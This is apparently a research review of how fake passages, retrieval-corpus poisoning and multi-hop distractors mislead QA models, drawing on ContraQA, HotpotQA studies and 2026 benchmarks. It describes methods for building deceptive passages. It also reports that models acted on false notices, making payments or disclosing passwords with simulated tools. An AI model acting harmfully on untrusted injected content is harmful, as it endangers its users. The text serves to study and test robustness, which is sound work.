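EM therefore gives credit for answers taken from passages that are false elsewhere. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the date, but it means the average losses of 18% and 22% include many questions whose answers the fakes didn't change. These averages understate the risk when an editor has changed the answer. The 53% loss under the targeted attack is a better guide to that risk.

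### People answering the same questions

Pan and colleagues then gave people 500 questions, each with one real and three fake passages, and compared their answers with those of DeBERTa-V3.

| | With unrelated passages | With fake passages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.57 | 69.13 | 17.44 |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 87.25 | 75.00 | 12.25 |

People and the model did equally well with unrelated passages, so people had no general difficulty with the task or with marking the exact words of an answer. They scored about six points lower than the model when the passages were fake. A score based on 500 questions has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the model's lead is uncertain, but the 17-point drop in human accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

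Distractor sentences gave almost the opposite result. Under AddOneSent, people lost far less accuracy than the models did. A careful person can see that a distractor describes a different event. A fake passage gives a different answer about the same event, so a careful person can see that the passages disagree but can't tell from reading them which one is wrong.

At first sight, people still did much better than chance, because only one passage in four was real. That comparison assumes that every fake gave a false answer. If k of the three fakes do so and the others keep the true answer, someone who picks a passage at random and reads it as well as before can expect this score:

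expected EM = EM with unrelated passages × (1 − k/4)

| Fakes with a false answer, on average | Expected for people | Expected for DeBERTa-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Two of three | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Three of three | 21.6 | 21.8 |

If one fake in three contained a false answer, the people's 69.13 would be only slightly above what random choice gives. If all three did, it would be more than three times as high. Random choice would match the human score exactly if an average of 0.8 fakes per question contained a false answer. That is plausible because random choice would also explain RoBERTa-large's loss in the 2021 test if 30% of human-written fakes contained false answers, or an average of 0.9 in every three fakes. The 2021 estimate assumes random choice too, so it can't prove that people were guessing, but a score of 69 is weak evidence that they could recognise true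 passages.

### Why reading alone can't settle a contradiction

Two versions of the Super Bowl paragraph could be equally well written but date the game differently, one to February 7, 2016 and the other to December 7, 2015. The February date is correct, but in a hypothetical world where the game took place in December, a forger could have written the February version. A reader in that world would have the same two texts. Any method that looks only at the texts must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them, no matter how intelligent or attentive the reader is.

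Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where help can come from. Call the two claims A and B. After reading the two texts, the odds in favour of A are:

P(A | texts) / P(B | texts) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(texts | A) / P(texts | B)]

The first bracket is what the person believed before reading. The second compares how likely these texts would be if A were true and if B were true. If the person has no earlier belief about the date and a forger could have produced either text equally well, both brackets equal 1. The odds are then even, so the best possible score on such pairs is 50%.

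Accuracy can exceed 50% only if something moves one of the brackets away from 1. Prior knowledge changes the first bracket, even when it doesn't include the date itself. For example, a football fan who knows that the Super Bowl follows the regular season, which runs until around the turn of the year, can reject December immediately. Information about the source changes the second bracket, because a false date is less likely on the league's own website than on an anonymous page. Traces of editing also change the second bracket, since an altered text may contain slips that an original would not.

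The argument depends on the texts being equally fluent and consistent, and actual fakes often aren't. In the sample given to ContraQA's crowdworkers, the 48th Super Bowl still has the Roman numeral L, which means 50, an error readers can notice without knowing anything about football. The argument also covers only contradictions about facts outside the text. If a passage gives a birth year, a year of death and an age that don't add up, readers can tell from arithmetic alone that something is wrong.

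### Which cues were available

Prior knowledge could have helped both people and models. SQuAD's articles are a sample of the most prominent pages in English Wikipedia, so many questions concern well-known people and events. DeBERTa-V3 may have an advantage because its pretraining text included Wikipedia, possibly including the original versions of some altered paragraphs. An extractive model can't generate an answer from memory, but a familiar statement could still raise its confidence in a span.

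The original language models in *Fact or Facsimile?* suggest that such an effect is possible. Without any supporting document, they preferred the true continuation about two and a half times as often as chance. However, they chose based on how predictable each text was, and the test doesn't show why a text was predictable. A model may find a sentence predictable because it knows the fact, because it has seen that exact sentence, or because small alterations made the other versions slightly awkward.

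Source information explains little in ContraQA, where the passages are anonymous copies of one another. On the web, people can see where a passage comes from, and they use that information. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, annotators looked at up to ten Google results per question, with the website names. They found more than one answer for about 25% of questions selected as unambiguous. When the results disagreed, the annotators most often justified their choice by the number of results that supported it. They also often relied on trust in the source and on their own memory or common sense, but rarely mentioned the publication date.

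If three editors change different details of the same paragraph, most versions will still agree on any one detail, and the answer they share is usually the original. A person who compares four versions can use this agreement, but the model in the 2021 test couldn't because it scored each passage separately. The advantage disappears if every editor changes the same answer, and forgers can agree on one false answer in advance. On the open web, there isn't always a clear majority. In the Google study, only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the results supported.

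Pan and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell most of ContraQA's real and fake passages apart, which shows that the editing left traces. Some are visible to anyone, as in an altered sentence about child labour, where boycotts may "prevent these children from to more dangerous or strenuous professions". Others may be statistical patterns that a person would never notice but that affect a model's confidence, which is one possible reason why DeBERTa-V3 lost less accuracy than people did. A trace is only indirect evidence about a particular answer, because a clumsy sentence shows that someone has edited the passage, but a date two sentences later may be untouched.

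The question can also give the real passage away, because SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote each question while looking at the real paragraph. A question that asks where Denver beat Carolina presupposes that Denver won, so it favours the real passage over a fake in which the San Francisco 49ers won. Even without such a giveaway, the question fits the original wording best, so a reader that relies on shared words may prefer the real passage without knowing that it is true. People who search the web haven't seen the true page first, so their questions would contain fewer such hints.

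ContraQA's scores can't show how much people and models gain from prior knowledge, traces of editing, or questions that fit one version of a passage better than the other. An experiment with invented people and events could help separate these cues. Researchers would write two versions of each passage with equal care and randomly choose which to call real, so that neither prior knowledge nor traces of editing would identify it. They would also write questions that fit both versions equally well. People and models should then score no better than chance whenever the versions disagree. Restoring one cue at a time would show how much each improves accuracy.

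## Which fake passages cause most of the errors?

In the 2021 version of the ContraQA paper, Pan and colleagues concluded that machine-made fakes were generally less deceptive than human-written ones. In the final version, published in November 2023, they concluded that machine-made fakes from BART-FG were as deceptive as human-written ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from changes in the test. One human-written fake causes more errors than one made by replacing random phrases. Fakes made by replacing names, dates and numbers seem to cause about as many errors as human-written ones, at least on SQuAD.

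### Two counts of wrong answers

Both versions trace each wrong answer to its error source, the passage from which the reader took it. If all the fakes were equally deceptive, each would supply the same share of the errors. The two tests used different sets of fakes:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written fakes | 1 | 1 |
| BART-FG, replacing phrases | 3 | 1 |
| BART-FG, replacing entities | 0 | 1 |
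| GPT-2, continuing from the opening | 1 | 0 |
| Human share if all fakes were equal | 20% | 33% |
| Machine share if all fakes were equal | 80% | 67% |
| Result | Human 31.8%, machines 68.2% | Most errors from machine-made fakes, no human advantage |

Machine-made passages supplied most of the wrong answers in 2021 too, simply because they were four of the five fakes. Compared one to one, the human-written fake supplied 1.87 times as many errors as the average machine-made one. If it had kept that lead against only two machine-made rivals, its share in 2023 would have been:

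1.87 / (1.87 + 1 + 1) = 48%

Machine-made passages would then have accounted for the other 52%, so the statement that they caused most of the errors is compatible with the 2021 result. The change is that the human-written fake no longer stood out.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2021 test had 10,218 questions and RoBERTa-large got several thousand of them wrong, so the 31.8% is accurate to about two points. A better explanation is that the final version compared the human-written passages with different fakes. It dropped GPT-2's passages, which had done little more harm than unrelated text, and added the entity fakes. This would lower the share of errors caused by human-written passages even if those passages were just as deceptive as before.

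The readers also changed. The 2021 count is for RoBERTa-large, while the final version added newer models such as Longformer and DeBERTa-V3. When the real passage appeared with one fake of each kind instead of unrelated passages, exact match (EM) fell by 12.3 points for DeBERTa-V3, 14.1 for ELECTRA, 15.0 for Longformer, 15.9 for RoBERTa and 17.7 for SpanBERT. The readers may also differ in which fakes mislead them, so the change of readers could account for some of the shift.

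### Harm per edit

The 2021 version has a cleaner comparison, in which RoBERTa-large received the real passage and only one fake, so the number of fakes couldn't affect the result. The model's EM was 72.02 with a human-written fake and 77.51 with one from BART-FG's strongest setting.

People also lowered accuracy more while changing less of the text. For each method, the table divides the accuracy lost, compared with adding one unrelated passage, by the share of the text changed.

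| Method | EM points lost | Text changed | Points lost per 1% of text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 13.0 | 19% | 0.67 |
| BART-FG, one phrase per sentence | 3.6 | 25% | 0.14 |
| BART-FG, two phrases per sentence | 6.1 | 38% | 0.16 |
| BART-FG, three phrases per sentence | 7.5 | 46% | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 1.9 | 54% | 0.04 |

The three BART-FG settings do nearly the same damage per word changed, so the differences between them could come from how much text each one changes. Human edits did about four times as much damage per word as BART-FG's, so the amount of text changed can't explain that gap.

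One possible reason is that people chose better phrases to change. Their instructions asked for edits to important details, while BART-FG picked phrases at random. People may also have written more convincing falsehoods. The EM scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Hit rate and acceptance rate

A fake passage causes an error in two steps. It must contain a false answer to the question asked, and the reader must then prefer that answer to the true one. Call the chance of the first step the hit rate and the chance of the second, once the first has happened, the acceptance rate. Then:

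share of questions lost to a fake = hit rate × acceptance rate

A less convincing method can cause more errors if it has a higher hit rate. The following numbers are invented, for 100 questions with three fakes each:

| Fake | Questions with a false answer | Acceptance rate | Errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 30 | 40% | 12 | 33% |
| Entities replaced | 50 | 30% | 15 | 42% |
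| Phrases replaced | 36 | 25% | 9 | 25% |

The entity fake causes the most errors because it changes the relevant answer more often. The human-written fake is the most convincing of the three, but it causes exactly the share of errors expected if all three were equal.

Each share also depends on which other fakes are present. Suppose a weak GPT-2 passage replaces the entity fake. It gives false answers to 10 questions, and the model accepts 20% of them. That causes 2 errors, and the human share rises from 33% to 12/23, or 52%. This assumes that the other acceptance rates stay the same, but removing a strong fake would probably raise them.

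The single-fake test of 2021 measures only the product of the hit rate and the acceptance rate. Compared with one unrelated passage, a human-written fake lowered RoBERTa-large's score by 15.2%, and a fake from BART-FG's strongest setting lowered it by 8.8%. If both kinds of fake had a hit rate of 45%, the model accepted the false answer in 34% of the human-written hits and 20% of the BART-FG hits. If the hit rates were instead 60% for human-written fakes and 30% for BART-FG's, the acceptance rates would be 25% and 29%, making BART-FG's falsehoods slightly more convincing. The 2021 result therefore shows only that human-written fakes did more harm, possibly because they changed the right facts more often.

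Search results from the 2023 version suggest a human hit rate of at least roughly 45%. When Pan and colleagues added the human-written fakes to their large collection, BM25's top five results included a fake with a fabricated answer for 44.6% of the questions. This figure is a rough minimum because each real paragraph has only one human-written fake, and BM25 misses some of them. The estimate could still be too high if the count also included fakes of neighbouring paragraphs that happened to contain a plausible wrong answer.

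If the estimate is right, RoBERTa-large accepted a human-written falsehood at most about a third of the time, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random between the two passages. The questions tend to fit the real paragraph's wording, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the model recognised the truth.

### Are most SQuAD answers names?

In the collection test, entity replacement lowered accuracy slightly more than phrase replacement did. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is probably because most answers in SQuAD are named entities. The breakdown of answer types by Rajpurkar and colleagues gives this explanation only limited support:

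| Answer type | Share of answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Location | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| Other named entity | 15.3% | 32.6% |
| Date | 8.9% | 41.5% |
| Other number | 10.9% | 52.4% |

Only a third of the answers are names in the ordinary sense. Entities make up more than half of the answers only if dates and numbers are counted, as they are by the software that finds entities to replace. Common noun phrases such as "property damage" make up 31.8%, almost as many as names.

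Phrase replacement can in principle change more answers, because most SQuAD answers are complete grammatical phrases. The entity method's advantage must therefore come from where it makes its edits. It concentrates them on the details that just over half of the questions ask about, while the phrase method spreads them across the whole sentence.

Entity replacement also leaves a false answer of the right type in the passage. If a program changes "February 7, 2016" to "December 7, 2015", the fake passage still contains an answer to a question about the date. A program that replaces the whole verb phrase may remove the date without supplying another. The fake passage then offers no false date, so the model is more likely to take its answer from the real passage. The type-matching shortcut would strengthen this effect.

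Judging by the answer types in SQuAD, entity fakes, which replace only names, dates and numbers, can directly change at most about 52% of the answers. Human-written fakes changed an estimated 45% or more, so the two methods may have similar hit rates. If they also cause similar numbers of errors, entity fakes that change the answer probably mislead the models about as often as human-written ones do. Pan and colleagues prefer a different explanation for the success of machine-made fakes, that most SQuAD questions are too shallow for subtle human edits to matter.

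### When machine-made fakes crowd out the truth

In the collection test, machine-made fakes cost DeBERTa-V3 about three times as many points as human-written ones. The search results support the explanation that much of this difference comes from the number of fakes:

| Fakes in the collection | Misleading fake ranked first | Misleading fake in the top five | Real passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
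| None | | | 76.0% |
| Human-written | 7.1% | 44.6% | 74.2% |
| Phrases replaced | 23.6% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Entities replaced | 21.3% | 48.8% | 48.9% |

All three kinds of fake put a fabricated answer in the top five for nearly half of the questions. But human-written fakes pushed the real passage out of the top five for fewer than 2% of the questions, while machine-made fakes did so for more than a quarter. The reader model can't use the real passage if it never receives it, however unconvincing the fakes are.

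The human-written fakes made up 0.2% of the collection. A mixture of human-written and machine-made fakes made up 4.0% and lowered EM by 14.2 points. The mixture had twenty times as many fakes as the human-written set but caused only 3.4 times the loss, partly because extra copies compete with each other for the same questions.

The two machine methods also appear to differ little in the table. Entity fakes put a misleading passage in the top five slightly more often than phrase fakes, but phrase fakes more often put one in first place. Accuracy differed by 2.1 points with BM25 and 2.8 with ColBERT-V2, which is small compared with the losses from either method.

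### Wrong answers that nobody planted

Counting error sources shows which passage a wrong answer came from, but the answer may not be the falsehood that the editor planted. Longpre and colleagues make this distinction in their tests with a single altered passage. They take questions that a model answered correctly from the original passage, replace the answer in the passage and sort the model's new responses into three categories:

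- **Original:** the model still gives the old answer.
- **Substitute:** the model gives the planted answer.
- **Other:** the model gives neither.

Their extractive reader, a RoBERTa model, almost never gave the original answer, since the program had removed it from the passage. But it gave an answer that was neither the original nor the new name at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA, a dataset it hadn't been trained on. In those cases, changing one name made the reader miss a question it had answered correctly before the change.

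Longpre and colleagues then examined 40 of these other answers by hand. They did the same for T5, a model that writes its answers and so isn't limited to words in the passage.

| What the other answer was | Extractive reader | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the original answer | 10% | 7.5% |
| A version of the planted answer | 25% | 12.5% |
| Another correct answer | None | 12.5% |
| Unrelated words from the passage | 65% | 17.5% |
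| An invention not in the passage | None | 47.5% |
| Something else | None | 2.5% |

Some of these responses count as "other" only because exact match is strict. For example, when the planted answer was "New Amsterdam", a model that had accepted the falsehood answered "Amsterdam". In most of its responses, though, the extractive reader really did give a different answer from the planted one. One altered passage says the United States has "1000 sq metres farmers" and 757,900 agricultural workers. Asked how many farmers there are, a model answered 757,900 instead of the absurd planted answer.

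The extractive reader switched to unrelated text that nobody had planted in an estimated 10% of the questions it had previously answered correctly (65% of a 15% category). The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 examples. Poor substitutions probably caused some of these errors, since human annotators also sometimes failed to choose the planted answer.

An edit can change a model's answer even when the passage stays true. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with an alias, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", T5 gave neither the original name nor the alias at least 15% of the time. In a sample of these other answers, 40% were variants of the original answer and so essentially right, 27.5% were unrelated words from the passage, and 15% were made up.

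Some of the ContraQA errors traced to a fake passage may therefore have nothing to do with its false facts. The crowdworkers' longer edits could cause the model to return an irrelevant phrase, or a correct answer that exact match rejects because its wording has changed. Counting how often the model returned the planted answer would separate the errors caused by false facts from the others.

The choice of false answer also matters. When the planted answer was a person's name, T5 gave it more often if the person was famous, on questions that resembled its training data. With obscure names, it more often gave the original answer or some other one. Fame had no consistent effect on questions whose answers were absent from the training data.

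Absurd replacements misled T5 even less often, again on questions close to the training data. When a name or other words replaced a date or number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. T5 may have detected that the planted answer couldn't be right, but it could give the original answer only because it had memorised it.

### Passages written by large language models

BART-FG is far weaker than current language models, so its results are weak evidence about the fakes those models can write. Chen and Shu (2023) found in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* that misinformation written by language models can be harder for people and detectors to spot than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. But a passage that is hard to detect isn't necessarily more likely to change a reader's answer. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*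 reports that different features persuade people and machines, so human judgements are a poor guide to a passage's effect on a question-answering model.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) measures that effect more directly. Each question comes with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model to help answer it. The experiment keeps only questions for which exactly one passage leads the reader to the correct answer, then gives the reader both passages in random order. When the generated passage is wrong, it has already led the reader to a false answer on its own, so the hit rate is 100% by design and the test measures only the acceptance rate.

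Models strongly preferred the generated passage. The EM scores for models that read their own generated passages were:

| Reader and dataset | Only the generated passage is right | Only the Wikipedia passage is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 70.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 81.2 | 22.2 |

When the generated passage was wrong, GPT-4 answered correctly less than a fifth of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone.

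The models preferred the generated passage even when it conflicted with their own knowledge, so agreement with that knowledge can't be the only reason for the preference. They also preferred passages written by other language models. The generated passages resembled the question more closely than the retrieved ones did, and the preference was stronger when this difference was larger. The generated passages were also complete texts, while the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words. Length doesn't explain the preference, because the two kinds of passage had almost the same average length.

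These results show that a question-answering model can choose the answer in a false machine-written passage over the one in a true human-written passage. They don't show that machines write better fakes than people, because the experiment included no false passages written by people. A person might mislead the model just as well by writing a complete false passage that repeats the words of the question. The errors in the generated passages were also unintentional, so a model instructed to deceive might write more or less effective ones.

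A more recent comparison, *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It asked language models to rate the credibility of texts on a seven-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B rated genuine news 2.2 points higher than false claims from fact-checking archives, but rated genuine public information only 0.4 points higher than passages written by language models. For Gemma 2 27B, the differences were 2.1 and 0.6 points. The smaller differences may not mean that the models are worse at recognising machine-written falsehoods, because a high credibility rating for a machine-written passage was often correct. Human annotators checked 150 of these passages and found that 114 were true, 28 were impossible to verify, 8 were misleading and none was verifiably false.

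A model's credibility rating of a text also doesn't reliably predict how the model will use it. In a separate experiment, Kanaan and colleagues gave five models false notices with requests to do things such as make a payment or disclose a password. Each model rated the notice's credibility before a user asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools. When the models had rated a notice 3 or lower, Gemini 3.6 Flash still carried out the harmful action 27% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 99% of the time.

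## Do shallow questions explain why swapping names is enough?

Pan and colleagues found no advantage for human-written fakes in their final experiments, and they suspected that SQuAD's questions were the reason. They suggest that most of these questions need little reasoning, so a program can change the answer by replacing a name or a phrase. A crowdworker who swaps "former" and "latter" writes a subtler fake, but few questions depend on that change. There is good evidence that SQuAD's questions are shallow, but much less that this is why the human advantage disappeared. Questions that take several steps to answer also give models little protection against fakes.

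### How much text does a SQuAD question need?

Pan and colleagues support their claim by citing *Learning to Ask* by Du, Shao and Cardie (2017). Du and colleagues trained a network to turn a sentence from SQuAD into a question. They also paired each of 346 SQuAD questions with the sentence that contains its answer, and sorted the pairs by how much text a person would need to write the question.

| What the writer needs | Pairs | Share |
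|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence with the answer | 243 | 70.2% |
| More of the paragraph | 68 | 19.7% |
| More of the article | 2 | 0.6% |
| Outside knowledge, or the pair doesn't match | 33 | 9.5% |

Writing a question can require more of the passage than answering it. Suppose a sentence reads "He returned to Smiljan in 1873" and the question is "Where did Tesla return to in 1873?" The writer needs an earlier sentence to know who "he" is, but a reader can find "Smiljan" without it. The 70% figure is therefore probably too low for the share of questions that can be answered from one sentence.

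Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, counted the sentences needed to answer each of 50 random questions from SQuAD's development set. One sentence was enough for 90% of the questions, two for 6%, and three or more for 2%. The paragraph doesn't fully support an answer to the remaining question, which asks for a famous English Victorian author, because it names Charles Dickens without describing him. With only 50 questions, the true share that need just one sentence could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, a large majority even at the low end.

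Models don't need the whole paragraph either. DCN+, a strong model at the time, had an F1 of 83.1 with whole paragraphs. When Min and colleagues trained and tested it on only the sentence containing the answer, its F1 rose to 85.1, probably because the shorter text contained fewer wrong candidate answers.

So for most SQuAD questions, changing one detail in one sentence is enough to make a passage give a false answer, even if everything else in it stays true.

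### One sentence can still require careful reading

A question that depends on one sentence isn't always easy. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions that DCN+ got wrong even when it had only the right sentence. In 58% of them, the model's answer was acceptable but worded differently from the reference answer, and in another 34% the sentence or the question was complicated. In one such sentence, Denver's defence sacks the quarterback seven times and forces him into three turnovers, and the question asks for the number of turnovers.

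Subtle edits can also change the answer to a question that can be answered from one sentence. ContraQA gives the example of exchanging "former" and "latter" in a sentence that compares the analysis of algorithms with complexity theory. In the original, the latter field "asks a more general question", so if someone asks which field does this, the answer is complexity theory. After the exchange, the answer is the analysis of algorithms, although no name has changed.

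The number of sentences needed to answer a question is therefore only loosely related to whether a subtle edit changes the answer. A better version of the hypothesis would be that SQuAD's questions mostly ask for details the text states outright, and seldom ask how those details relate.

Shallow questions can't by themselves explain why human-written fakes stood out in Pan and colleagues' 2021 test but lost their lead in the next experiment, since both used SQuAD.

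### Two-step questions that take one step

HotpotQA is a possible test of the hypothesis because crowdworkers wrote its roughly 113,000 questions to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In the usual setup, a model receives ten paragraphs: the two that the question writer used and eight that a search program picked because their words resemble the question.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that can't combine information from different paragraphs. It uses BERT to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, producing a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. The model had an F1 of 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best model on the public leaderboard at the time.

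One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The model is meant to learn from the paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph on the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can again use the type-matching shortcut and skip the paragraph on the reserve.

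People can skip steps too. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions, in which a name in one key paragraph leads to a second key paragraph. Students who had all ten paragraphs scored 87.37, while another group, who lacked the first key paragraph, still scored 82.06.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required both steps. In 35, as with the bonobo, the other paragraphs contained no other plausible answer. Another 26 included unnecessary conditions. For instance, one asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company has only one founder, so the shipbuilding detail isn't needed. Eight were single-paragraph questions to begin with, and four had faulty reference answers.

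Questions that compare two things were harder to answer from one paragraph. When a question clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two authors was born first, the one-paragraph reader scored 54.46, close to what guessing between two options would give.

Min and colleagues also tried to make the shortcut fail by choosing harder distractor paragraphs. For each question, they took the 50 best-matching paragraphs and kept the eight that their reader model rated most likely to contain an answer. The reader's F1 fell to 46.84. After retraining on paragraphs chosen in the same way, its F1 recovered to 60.10, although it still read one paragraph at a time. Even the harder paragraphs must therefore contain clues that make the first step unnecessary. The recovery may overstate how many such clues there are, because the test paragraphs were the ones that misled the original reader, and the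 retrained reader may have different weaknesses.

Repeating ContraQA's comparison on ordinary HotpotQA questions would therefore mostly test one-step questions again. A fair test would first have to remove the questions that people or models can answer without one of the key paragraphs.

### Documents that block the one-step route

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a one-step route in 26 of 50 bridge questions and wrote a program, AddDoc, to block it. One of their examples asks where the company that employed Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. An article on Warrier, an Indian singer, names the company as Tata Consultancy Services. A second article places the company's headquarters in Mumbai. None of the other documents mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai by looking for that word. AddDoc builds a rival document as follows:

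1. It copies the article that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer with a word that has similar uses, so "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
3. It replaces the article's title with a random one. "Tata Consultancy Services" becomes "Valencia Street Circuit", the name of a Spanish motor-racing track.
4. It adds a real article about the racing track, so that a model can't reject the rival document just because its title appears nowhere else.

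The new document describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an Indian information technology company with headquarters in Delhi. A model that looks only for a headquarters now has two candidates, while one that first identifies Warrier's employer has only one, because nothing connects him to the racing track.

The third step makes the Delhi document a distractor and not a fake passage. If AddDoc had kept the company's real name, the article would have contradicted the original, and following both steps correctly would have led to Delhi. Jiang and Bansal changed the name to prevent this, and found no contradictions in a sample of 50 examples. In the main test, AddDoc made four rival documents for each article that contained the answer, and each added document took the place of an irrelevant one. The EM scores were:

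| Reader | Ordinary documents | With AddDoc's documents |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 |
| One-step, also trained to mark the supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 |

The two-step reader handles one part of the question at a time, for example Warrier's employer and then its headquarters. It lost 27% of its score, while the basic one-step reader lost 37%. Learning to mark the supporting sentences reduced the loss to 21%. Training on AddDoc's documents raised the basic reader's score on them to 37.65.

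Jiang and Bansal also looked at cases in which the new documents turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 96.3% of them, a one-step reader's answer included text from at least one rival document. Every rival document came from the same program, so this figure can't show whether a person would have written a better rival document. Some answers also started in one document and ended several documents later, so they had no single source.

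### A complete chain with the wrong ending

Unlike earlier models, large language models don't seem to be misled by AddDoc. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* and found no loss. With AddDoc's documents, Llama 2 13B's F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama 2 70B's rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral's stayed at 58.0.

Bhuiya and colleagues point out that AddDoc's documents don't connect to the rest of the text. Nothing else refers to the Valencia company, so a model that looks for connections can ignore it. They therefore created pairs of paragraphs that form a complete chain and differ from the question in one detail.

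One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Bhuiya and colleagues split it into two smaller questions, one about the arena's name and one about its capacity. Software then changed "home" to "playoff" in the first, and GPT-4 wrote a paragraph for each question. In the first paragraph, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that arena has 4,500 seats. In the true paragraphs, the home arena is the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. Both pairs of paragraphs lead to an answer, and only the word "home" in the original question shows which pair to use.

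GPT-4 itself failed on another example, which asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The right answer is Adam Dawes, who remade Spy Hunter. In the false chain, Atari Corporation developed a similar 1983 game, which Jonathan Fields remade in 2003. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. The starting scores differ because the two tests used different questions, and there were only 250 questions in all. The other models' scores fell more. The table's last two columns compare false paragraphs that form a chain against paragraphs taken from unrelated chains.

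| Model | Original F1 | F1 with false paragraphs | Points lost, connected | Points lost, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

Longformer, the only older reader in the table, lost more when the paragraphs didn't connect, which is consistent with relying on matching words. Three of the four language models lost more when the paragraphs did connect, so their ability to follow a chain may have made them easier to mislead with a false one.

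Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that people have no difficulty with these passages, but their evidence is mixed. Five people answered 49 multiple-choice questions using only the relevant lines and averaged 70.6% correct. A lenient form of majority voting raised this to 84.6%. Nobody answered the same questions without the false lines, so it isn't clear how many of the mistakes those lines caused.

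### False evidence and newer models

Two benchmarks from 2026 repeat this kind of test with newer models, including some that reason at length before they answer. Both add evidence that models are still vulnerable when a question takes several steps to answer.

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, started from MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps. A language model replaced every answer in the chain with an invented name and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. This prevented models from answering from memory, and both models that Yun and colleagues tried without the paragraphs got every question wrong. For a question with N steps, the program then added N false chains, each of which leaves the correct chain at a different step. The EM scores were:

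| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Invented facts plus false chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.08 | 50.86 | 47.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.96 | 24.77 | 19.30 |

The false chains lowered Gemini's score on invented facts by 3.1 points, or 6%, and the much smaller Qwen model's by 22%. Gemini's drop may be as large as 6.6 points, because Yun and colleagues' main results give it 44.27 on the complete benchmark. Either way, false chains explain less than half of the gap in scores between the original questions and the benchmark. The rest could come from the models' memories of the real facts, as Yun and colleagues believe, or partly from faults in the rewritten paragraphs.

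Scores were lowest on the questions with the most steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 43.52 on two-step questions to 31.11 on four-step ones, while Gemini fell only from 44.89 to 40.74. Questions with more steps are harder anyway, and here they also come with more false chains. Without scores on clean text for each number of steps, we can't tell whether false evidence does more harm on questions with more steps.

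In CRiT-QA, the false chains describe different relationships from the ones in the question, so they are closer to distractors than to contradictions. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested direct contradictions on both one-step and multi-step questions. In one condition, the true answer comes from a database entry, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". GPT-4o swapped a plausible wrong answer into the entry, then wrote the false evidence in the style of Wikipedia. The prompt warned each model that the evidence might conflict.

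| Model | One step, clean | One step, false text | Share lost | Multi-step, clean | Multi-step, false text | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 24.1% | 89.3 | 69.2 | 22.5% |
| o3-mini | 90.1 | 66.7 | 26.0% | 83.7 | 60.0 | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 84.2 | 62.7 | 25.5% | 89.8 | 56.3 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 70.4 | 20.4% | 87.6 | 61.1 | 30.3% |

Eleven of the twelve models tested, all but GPT-5.1, lost a larger share of their F1 on multi-step questions than on one-step questions. But the two sets of questions differ in more than the number of steps. They come from different datasets, and the false text made the input much longer for the multi-step questions, while it replaced true text for the one-step questions. Still, these results give no sign that extra steps protect a model.

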